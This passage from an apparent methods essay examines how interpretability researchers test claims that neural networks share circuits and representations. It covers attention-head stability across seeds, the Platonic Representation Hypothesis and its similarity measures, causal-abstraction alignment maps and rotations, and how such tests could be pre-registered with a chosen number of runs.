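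This test could have failed, but it was not very strict. A share of 50% leaves half of a step to heads that the algorithm doesn't mention, and nobody had said beforehand how low a share would count as a different algorithm. For the first step, a head needed only to score above average for induction or duplicate detection and then pass a check by eye. The models also differed. Pythia-160M did not use the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used, and heads that lower the probability of repeated words helped in Pythia but had hindered in GPT-2 small. All the models tested came from one family, with one training run for each size.

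### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit for names in GPT-2 medium, with small differences. They then had that model read a list of coloured objects and state the colour of one, a task with no obvious connection to names. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. A better comparison than chance is the circuit for completing a range of years, which has essentially no overlap with the one for names in GPT-2 small. The method therefore does not produce high overlap for every pair of tasks.

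GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colours right. Merullo and colleagues noticed that its inhibition heads were active but suppressed right and wrong colours alike. When they adjusted four heads to act as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the names circuit. This is a more severe test than counting shared heads, because a repair based on a mistaken account of the circuit would probably have failed.

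The overlap is between two tasks in one network, so it doesn't show that different networks share a circuit. The only evidence on that question is the replication from GPT-2 small to medium, which adds one model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) discusses this work and warns against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

### Retraining the same model fifty times

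Wang and colleagues compared features in two Pythia models that differed only in seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across seeds. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, varying the depth, number of heads, optimizer and whether the model had layers other than attention. They trained each configuration from 50 seeds, except the two versions of GPT-2 small, which they trained from five.

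For any text, a head produces a table of how much each token attends to each earlier one. Bali and colleagues took each head in one model, found the head with the most similar tables over 100 prompts in the same layer of a model trained from a different random seed, and averaged this best similarity over all the other seeds. In a typical eight-layer model, the average fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. Deeper models had a larger dip. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Small and noisy correlations also gave some sign that unstable heads, those with low scores, matter more to performance in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

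Bali and colleagues conclude that circuits "are not as universal as their output prediction performance may suggest", and that universality is a matter of degree. The first conclusion is fair for heads, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated heads would get. Some similarity is automatic, because the first token of a text can attend only to itself, which gives every head's table the same first row. On a one-token prompt, any two heads would match perfectly. This may partly explain why stability fell as prompts got longer.

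The dip in the middle layers has a similar complication. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same layer resemble one another least in the middle layers. A head in an early layer full of near-identical heads can have a close match in another model even if no head there corresponds to it in particular, but a head in a middle layer can't. Comparing each best match with the similarity between arbitrary heads from the same layer would show how much of the dip remains after accounting for this.

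An attention table also shows where a head gets its information but not what the head does with it. Like the neuron matching in *Convergent Learning*, this procedure finds no good match for a head whose function is split between two heads in another model. The results are therefore stronger evidence against shared heads than against shared circuits.

The instability seems to vary with the optimizer and with the part of the model being compared. Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights during training, made heads considerably more stable in deeper models with almost no change in performance. AdamW is the usual choice for large language models, so the 0.70, which comes from models trained with Adam, may overstate how unstable their heads are. The residual stream, the running total to which all the heads add their output, was also more stable than the heads, but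 Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of the gap means little.

The team published the weights of all its models, so anyone could count how many have an induction head. If all 50 seeds of one configuration had one, the claim that more than 94% of such models have one would pass with severity 0.95.

### What, where and how in two code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as a loop or an import, Wilam wrote prompts that used the element and others in which its keyword appeared only incidentally, for example in a comment. An element's circuit consists of the neurons active on every prompt that uses it. Wilam measured the share of these neurons that are not active when the keyword appears only incidentally.

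Broadly the same elements had the highest share in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, however, the share peaked at layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The circuits also grew differently from layer to layer, with an early spike in Qwen and a gradual rise in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they represent it.

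The agreement on "what" is weaker evidence of shared circuits than this suggests. Two models could rank the elements similarly while using different neurons for each, because some keywords are more ambiguous than others. In Python, part of the correlation probably also comes from the 34 built-in functions, which score low in both models. Among the rest, Qwen's share for simple keywords such as "import" is more than three times its share for loops and other control structures, while DeepSeek's shares for the two groups are about the same. Reporting the correlation within each group would show how much agreement remains.

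The circuits' locations differ greatly between the two models, even after allowing for the models' different depths. This difference may still depend on how activity was measured. Wilam used the same fixed activation threshold for both models, although typical activations can differ between models and between layers. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron exceeded the threshold. Wilam's only test of the circuits by deleting neurons was for Python in Qwen, where four of seven elements passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.

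Two models are too few to tell whether the data, the architecture or chance caused the differences. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found matching features at about the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba. Those two models were trained on the same text, which suggests that data might matter more than architecture here. Wilam predicts that if a third model's peak comes early, its circuits will also grow smoothly and share more neurons between languages.

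### From the same heads to the same algorithm

Each of these results contradicts a different version of universality, and in most cases somebody has put forward a looser version that survives.

| Finding | What it contradicts | When the looser claim appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 seems to do induction in a second way | Strong universality for the induction circuit | In the same paper, which defines the heads by behaviour |
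| Heads in Pythia-160M change jobs | The idea that a circuit consists of particular heads, even in one training run | Afterwards, followed by tests on other checkpoints and sizes |
| Middle-layer heads match poorly across seeds | Strong universality for heads | Before, but only in general terms |
| Qwen and DeepSeek use different layers | A shared location for circuits | Before as a general expectation, with no figures |
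| Mamba writes information one position late | Identical circuits across architectures | Afterwards |

Chughtai and colleagues defined weak universality in 2023, before most of these results, so it was not invented to explain these failures. But the general idea that networks share algorithms does not specify which algorithm, or how much variation to expect, so it gains little support from being compatible with heads that differ. Tigges and colleagues deserve more credit because they applied measures developed on one small model to larger ones, where their account could have failed. They had, however, asked about the algorithm only after seeing heads change function, which resembles the McGill group's move to a more abstract account of modular addition.

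How easily the algorithm-level claim about induction can be refuted depends on how the algorithm is defined. If it is defined as the three steps above, with a record of the preceding word, GPT-2's second method already refutes the claim that all transformers rely on it alone. If it is defined only as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed", the claim can hardly fail, because almost any transformer that can repeat a random sequence will fit.

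The names circuit is a better candidate because a rival algorithm is plausible. A transformer could raise the probability of both names and then directly lower that of the repeated one, without inhibition heads steering the name movers. A model that reliably answered "Mary" in this way would refute the claim that all transformers share the algorithm. To test the weaker claim that most do, researchers could apply the three measures to the retrained Pythia models that Trott used, leaving out any that cannot do the task. They would first have to decide how small the inhibition heads' share must be to count as a failure, and how many failures would refute the claim.

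## Representational convergence and comparisons that can fit anything

A defender of universality who has already weakened the claim from particular heads to algorithms can weaken it further so that it no longer refers to components. On this looser view, two networks agree if they treat the same inputs as similar, whatever mechanisms they use. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and whether it looks true depends largely on how researchers measure similarity.

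### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a sleeping dog and the caption "a dog asleep on a sofa" are like two shadows of one event. A network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text might therefore learn the same model of the reality behind both.

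Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and probably more so as they grow. Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description, certain learners arrive at the same similarities between events from either kind of data.

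To test the idea on real models, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model placed closest to it. They did the same with the captions in the language model and counted how many of the ten were the same. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

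score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model A, and n is the number of items.

Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

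### Two measures that can disagree

The neighbour score ignores everything except the few closest items. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which uses every pair of items. For each model, one tabulates how similar every item is to every other, centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero, and calculates how well the two tables agree:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Here K and L are the centred tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A CKA of 1 means the tables are identical apart from scale.

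Suppose three models each place eight photographs along a line:

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lynx | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Wolf | 4 | 4 | 101 |
| Car | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Van | 101 | 103 | 4 |
| Boat | 103 | 101 | 103 |
| Ship | 104 | 104 | 104 |

Models A and B both place animals away from vehicles, but A places the cat next to the lynx and B places it next to the dog. No photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so their neighbour score (with k = 1) is 0, but their CKA is 0.999. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so their neighbour score is 1. However, C places the dog and the wolf with the boats, and the CKA between A and C is 0.004.

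Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They then switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours, arguing that CKA is too strict because the exact similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also found that the trend became clearer as they reduced k, the number of neighbours compared. Their argument is reasonable and they reported the change openly, but they adopted the new measure after CKA had failed to show a clear trend, so it gives a less severe test on the same models. New models or new kinds of data would give a better test.

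### Correcting for chance and size

Larger models might also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider models have longer activation vectors, which raises CKA even between unrelated representations when the set of pictures is fixed. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 30-layer models this way gives 900 chances of a high score, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models.

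To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they have a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. A raw score s becomes

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85.

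Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two models with the same layout must also have the same neighbours. This is true when the layouts match exactly, but Models A and B show that a CKA of 0.999 does not guarantee any shared neighbours.

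By Lakatos's criteria, the Aristotelian claim needs support beyond the data it was drawn from. Gröger and colleagues provide some by comparing language models with models trained on video. The neighbour score again rose with the language model's ability, but only for the two larger sizes of video model. They suggest that the smaller video models limited the score, which is plausible but needs its own test.

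The correction may have removed a real trend. The level of CKA that chance produces varies between layers, and is highest where activations vary in many directions. Shi and colleagues point out that when researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the layer with the highest chance level largely sets the threshold, even if the best real match is elsewhere. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, this calibration turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Global convergence is therefore still an open question. The neighbour score largely avoids this calibration problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

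Shi and colleagues also examined a proposal that models share a minimum spanning tree, a global structure made of the shortest set of links that connects all the items. About 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined nearest neighbours. Agreement on the tree therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1 and adds little independent support.

### A thousand pictures or fifteen million

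In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be the only other car. Two models will then share that neighbour even if they organise cars quite differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement would last when more pictures were added. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption that mentions the same make for a language model.

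With k = 10, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on the original pictures to 0.008 on 15 million pictures. Most of the remaining matches in the large sets were near-duplicates of the same picture. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the pictures, the score between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

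Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from comparing the models at a finer scale. This is correct, but the claim of a fully shared representation would have to hold at every scale. The same-type pairs are a good control because they were compared at the same finer scale and still agreed. The two studies are compatible if vision and language models share broad categories and arrange the details differently, much as Models A and B do.

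Huh and colleagues had already suggested that short captions limit how well vision and language models can match, because they leave out much of what is in a picture. They found that longer captions did raise the score. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that the gain levelled off at 100–250 words. On a measure that correlates all the distances in one model with those in the other, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

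Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. This is the fairest test of the hypothesis so far, because the hypothesis wasn't based on these models. On two of the original benchmarks, the old trend line still partly predicted how well the newer models would align with vision models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, it predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment. Koepke and colleagues give more weight to these four because the two older benchmarks are becoming too easy for recent models, but a defender of the hypothesis could object to that choice. They also kept the vision models fixed, so the test doesn't show what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

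Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's authors, for discussing these disagreements with them, but they do not report his answers. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the hypothesis to models that predict how an environment will change, and reports supporting evidence along with limits that depend on the architecture.

### What would low alignment refute?

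Huh and colleagues hypothesize that models' representations converge as the models grow. A score of 0.008 refutes the claim that present vision and language models have the same fine-grained representation, but Huh and colleagues never made that claim, and a low score today is compatible with any later degree of convergence. A flat trend is stronger evidence against their hypothesis, but only over the range of models studied.

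Huh and colleagues also restrict the hypothesis to models that perform well on many tasks, and suggest that full agreement requires inputs with enough information and models with enough capacity. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* likewise predicts convergence for any "sufficiently capable" model. These conditions are sensible, but unless researchers define them independently of the alignment score, they can always class a model that fails to converge as too small or too specialised.

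*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that researchers also have no consensus about the "Platonic object" that models are supposed to converge on, and that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, in which models learn the same statistics of their data, from a stronger one, in which they recover the structure of reality. It warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions rules out pure chance but cannot separate the two readings, because models trained on overlapping internet data could share its quirks.

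A falsifiable version of the convergence claim would have to include a rate. As an illustration, one could predict that, with k = 10 and a million pictures, the gap between vision–language agreement and vision–vision agreement will shrink by at least a fifth each time both models get ten times more training. Failure over the next two tenfold increases would refute that version but would not rule out slower convergence.

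Even a perfect score would leave most questions about features and circuits unanswered. Rotating all of a network's activations changes what every neuron responds to but leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. Two networks could therefore score perfectly on both measures and have no neuron in common.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Testing claims about shared algorithms requires a different comparison that involves the network's computation. The usual framework is causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if each intermediate step of the algorithm corresponds to part of the network's activations, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the step.

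Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the names task, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. In the example Kristi comes second and is then the giver, so the order is reversed and the answer is Juana. A researcher can test for this step in a network as follows:

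1. Run the network on the sentence about the mango.
2. Run it on another sentence, in which the names keep their order.
3. Copy the part of the activations that supposedly records the order from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

The share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

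Deciding what to copy is difficult because the network may not store the order in a few separate neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and translate the result back. In the simplest case, the map changes nothing and the researcher swaps whole neurons. Most studies use a linear map, roughly a rotation, and train it to make the swaps succeed. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated.

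### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the framework empty. Given any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map under which every swap succeeds, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
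- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify which inputs went into a swap and return activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

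The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one, using a small reversible network. When they applied it to Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the names task, the swaps succeeded essentially every time. In a Pythia with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, the most complex map worked almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

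In Mayo's terms, a successful match with an unrestricted map has almost no severity, because the method would have succeeded whether or not the network used the algorithm. Researchers who fit a new map to each of twenty networks could therefore report, as evidence of universality, that all twenty share the algorithm even if none of them uses it.

### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly tracked the model's own performance, so a linear match can at least fail. Allowing only linear maps also makes the claim easier to refute, unlike exception-barring, which excludes networks that contradict the claim.

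Allowing only linear maps needs a justification, because some features of real networks seem not to be linear, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues cannot offer a general one. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task themselves.

Researchers can also report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became sufficient. An eight-layer map reaches perfect accuracy even on an untrained network, so that result is uninformative, but perfect accuracy with a one-layer map distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity years earlier and never agreed on how to resolve it.

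Testing on new inputs also helps, but how much depends on how different they are from the training data. The maps worked on new sentences as long as the names had appeared in training, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. A map that had captured how the network tracks the order of names in general should have worked on new names too. Splitting the sentences at random would have hidden this failure, because the same names would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

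### Universality up to a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by Jordan McCann, is a middle case. It allows one rotation for each pair of networks at each point of comparison. A rotation allows much more freedom than matching neurons one by one, but it cannot fit everything because it preserves all distances. If one network places the cat beside the lynx and another places it beside the dog, no rotation will reconcile them.

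When McCann applied an SAE trained on one Pythia-70m to another seed's activations, the SAE explained between −211% and 75% of the variance. A negative figure means it did worse than always predicting the average activation. After one fitted rotation, it explained 85–99%.

That recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. As a control in a smaller transformer, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same average and overall spread as real activations. The SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in the noise, compared with about 98–99% for rotated activations from another seed. Noise has no features, so good reconstruction mainly shows that the rotation lined up the directions in which activations vary most. A better test is whether the same SAE features are active on the same text. On this test, the average correlation in Pythia-70m was close to zero before the rotation and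 between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. McCann finds that the rotations between seeds look completely random, so the directions of SAE features should also differ between seeds. Yet when McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed, the directions matched without any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9 in most layers of Pythia-70m. The closest of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.16. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Retraining them from different starting weights would test this.

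McCann's hypothesis makes predictions that could fail. An SAE should transfer between two checkpoints of one training run after a rotation, and in the one pair of Pythia-70m checkpoints that McCann tried, rotation raised the variance explained from −86% to 73%. The hypothesis should also hold for models with more than 10 billion parameters, which McCann has not tried. Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, should also work in another network after the same rotation. McCann calls this "confirmed qualitatively", but the experiment used unrotated vectors and found that they disturbed the second network's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first's. One would expect this if the networks use different coordinates, but it doesn't show that rotating the vectors solves the problem. Repeating the experiment with rotated vectors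 would be easy and would test the hypothesis more severely.

McCann concludes that both features and circuits are universal up to a rotation, but the evidence on circuits is against this. In the small transformer, McCann set a correlation of 0.99 as the threshold for success, then used one seed to predict how much each component would matter in the others. After the best alignment of the weights, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. The representations may well agree, at least roughly, up to a rotation, but the components that produce them seem to differ.

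### What to fix before comparing

The class of allowed maps largely determines what a comparison can discover, because each class ignores some differences between networks and preserves others:

| Allowed map | What it preserves | What would count against a match |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | What each neuron responds to | A neuron with no counterpart |
| One rotation | All distances between inputs | Two inputs that are close in one network and far apart in the other |
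| Any reversible linear map | What a linear classifier can read | A variable that such a classifier can read in only one network |
| Any reversible map | Only whether the network distinguishes two inputs | Two inputs that only one network distinguishes |

Researchers should choose the row before they see any scores, and give a reason for it. Someone who starts with neurons and moves down the table after each failure will eventually find a match. Researchers should choose the layers and the number of neighbours, k, at the same time, because these choices can also change the result. Shi and colleagues reversed a trend by changing how they treated the layers, and most of the agreement disappeared when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 while the collection grew.

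Researchers also have to test the map on data they didn't use to fit it, and the test inputs should differ from the fitting inputs in a way that matters to the claim. The names task needs new names, while a rotation between two language models could be fitted on news articles and tested on computer code. Repeating the procedure on untrained networks, with an equally flexible map, shows how much of the score comes from the map.

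A claim about many networks also requires limiting how the map is adapted to each network. A researcher could fit the map between the algorithm and one network, then transfer it to the others using only a rotation fitted on ordinary text, without retraining it on the task. If the swaps still succeeded with new names, the networks would have much more in common than their answers.

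## How a universality test could be pre-registered

Several disputes over universality depended on choices researchers made after seeing their results. Huh and colleagues changed their similarity measure when the first one showed only a weak trend, and the McGill group never said how far apart two attention designs would have to be to count as different. Pre-registration settles such choices in advance by having researchers record their hypothesis, method and criteria for success and failure before the test data exist, or at least before they have seen them, usually in a dated public archive. US law requires this for clinical trials, and many psychologists adopted it after well-known findings failed to replicate.

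### What registration adds to a test

A researcher who finds a circuit in eight runs out of ten may sincerely remember expecting about eight. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018), call an explanation built from known results a postdiction, and warn that hindsight makes it easy to misremember one as a prediction. Writing down the expected number, with a date, before the runs begin prevents this confusion.

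Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, ties preregistration to Mayo's idea of severity. Researchers write down their plan so that other people can judge how easily the claim could have failed. If they only wanted to avoid bias, a mental note would be enough. A registration should therefore state which results would show the prediction to be wrong, but many list only the planned analysis. Lakens also stresses that registering a study doesn't improve it, and that sometimes the record only shows that the test was uninformative.

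*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. It tested whether features labelled with a concept affect a model's predictions of that concept. Deleting the feature supported the label in 183 of 405 cases (45%), activating it did so in 65%, and at least one of the two did so in 70%. The study had specified deletion beforehand, so it reports the activation result separately. Without that commitment, a researcher could have published any of the three figures.

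The evidence that registration improves research is suggestive but incomplete. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of clinical trials in which positive results fell sharply once researchers had to register their main outcomes, but they acknowledge that experimental proof is lacking. Registration also doesn't guarantee full reporting. In one sample of registered studies, 70% of the published papers left out at least one outcome, although readers could detect these omissions only because the studies were registered.

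A test can be severe without registration. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo describes looking for a car whose tail fin matched a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to test it, but the match was still good evidence because hardly anything else could have left that shape. Wu and colleagues' accuracy guarantees for the S₅ networks are similar, because they hold no matter when someone thought of the explanation behind them.

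### Can it help a weak theory?

Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistics and the theory, and that preregistration does not strengthen a weak link. Suppose a team registers the prediction that half of all SAE features will correlate above 0.5 between seeds. No theory of universality implies either number, so the result would be hard to interpret whether or not the prediction held.

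The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He agrees with almost all of their main arguments and thinks nobody should glorify registration. But he defends it as a practical guard against bias, because theories are rarely strong enough to determine the analysis. He notes that even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi answer that researchers' preferences also shape the question, the design and the interpretation, and that registration doesn't prevent this. They add that existing data can test a good explanation rigorously, because such an explanation has implications beyond the facts that inspired it.

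The critics are right that theory should come before pre-registration, because a team that can't explain why training should produce circuit C will gain little from registering a threshold for it. But the claim that a given share of runs contain C can be tested without a deep theory. It needs a definition of C and a fair count, both of which researchers are tempted to adjust after seeing the results.

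Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that anyone can check whether a test is severe in Popper's sense after the fact, without knowing what the researcher planned. For Popper, a test is severe if the predicted result would be improbable without the hypothesis, and ideally if an accepted rival predicts something different. A registration that names a rival and states its conflicting prediction can meet both Popper's and Mayo's standards of severity.

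### Experience in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried pre-registration only occasionally. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Both used registered reports, a stricter form in which reviewers accept or reject a paper before its authors run the experiments. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that registered reports are harder to organise, because someone must find qualified reviewers for every plan, whereas ordinary pre-registration needs only a third party to date a document.

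The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen concluded, under the heading "The Case Against Registered Reports", that he could not make a case against them, though he did describe limits. Registered reports don't suit theory or exploratory work, the extra review slows down researchers who are racing to publish a new idea, and most AI conferences have a single deadline each year. None of the top 20 AI journals accepted registered reports when he checked.

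Hofman and colleagues designed a lighter, two-phase procedure. Before training a model, researchers record the question, data, measures of success and baselines. Before testing it, they record the final method, any changes to the first form, and whether they have already looked at the test data. This suits interpretability quite well, because a team usually has to explore some networks before it can define a circuit.

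Six PhD students tried the procedure on the task of predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. Several struggled to commit to one way of handling missing answers, and the interviewers had to remind some of them that the form required an exact plan. All but one saw benefits in the procedure. When Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which would have biased the final score. The students had just spent an hour on a procedure designed to prevent this, though six is a tiny sample.

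Some interpretability researchers already register their work. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the Mamba-2 architecture, registered its grid of interventions and main predictions, dated two later additions, and labelled the controls added during revision as post hoc. When its team repeated part of the grid on other text, one result held only for the original dataset, which the paper reports.

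### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it before generating the test data. Next they alter the mechanism, with controls, to see whether behaviour changes as expected. Finally they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

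Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update their state, a list of numbers, after each item. The mechanism concerned parts of the state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the registered rule's selections were correct, and the rule found 92.0% of what it should have. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds. Altering the weights of the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases when Bugaud scaled the problem up 12.5 times.

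The 13 rejections are encouraging because they show that the thresholds could exclude a hypothesis. They give less reason to believe the two survivors, since if all 15 hypotheses were false and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 54% of the time. Support for the survivors therefore has to come mainly from the new networks and the interventions.

Using Elman networks also made the task easier, because they are small enough to train by the hundred and theorists can prove a good deal about them. Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* identifies which pattern-recognition tasks allow a particular guarantee of correct behaviour on longer sequences. Nobody has comparable theorems for language models. Researchers studying those models would also have to find the mechanism with less reliable methods and decide what counts as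 the same mechanism in another network. The trial shows that the procedure can work when these problems are mostly absent.

Even a registered intervention can affect more than it should. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, also from 2026, proposes "mechanistic unit tests" to check for this. If a circuit is claimed to recognise negative film reviews, it should still do so when a review is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should not respond to "not terrible", which contains a negative word but isn't a negative judgement. Disabling the circuit should do little damage to unrelated abilities. The intervention should also perform better than a simple alternative that changes the network by a similar amount. The paper recommends plotting the intended effect against the unintended damage as the intervention gets stronger. In a small pilot on a compact version of GPT-2, looking only at the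 intended effect hid failures involving particular words and negation.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly pairs each kind of claim with a rival explanation and a control that could refute the claim. For a claim that a few components carry most of an effect, the control is a set of components of the same type, from the same layers, and of equal general importance. The claim fails if the control set recovers as much of the effect. Nandan and colleagues deleted universal neurons without a control of this kind.

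### How many runs?

Suppose a team wants to show that at least 95% of runs contain circuit C. If the true share were exactly 95%, 59 runs would all contain C with probability 0.95^59, or about 0.048. A perfect score on 59 runs therefore rules out a share of 95% or less at the 5% level, while 58 runs would just miss it. A team that wants to allow one failure needs 93 runs, because

0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.050.

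Larger samples don't make the standard any stricter, but they give a true claim a better chance of meeting it:

| Design | Passes if the share is 95% | Passes if it is 97% | Passes if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 runs, no failures | 4.8% | 17% | 55% |
| 93 runs, at most one failure | 5.0% | 23% | 76% |
| 124 runs, at most two failures | 5.0% | 28% | 87% |

The team has to choose one row and keep to it. Suppose it trains 59 networks, continues to 93 if one fails, and continues to 124 if two have failed by then. Each stage on its own would pass a true share of 95% about 5% of the time, but the whole procedure would pass it about 9% of the time. Mayo notes that Bayes factors are unaffected by this kind of stopping rule, so a team that uses them should also report the chance of passing by mistake.

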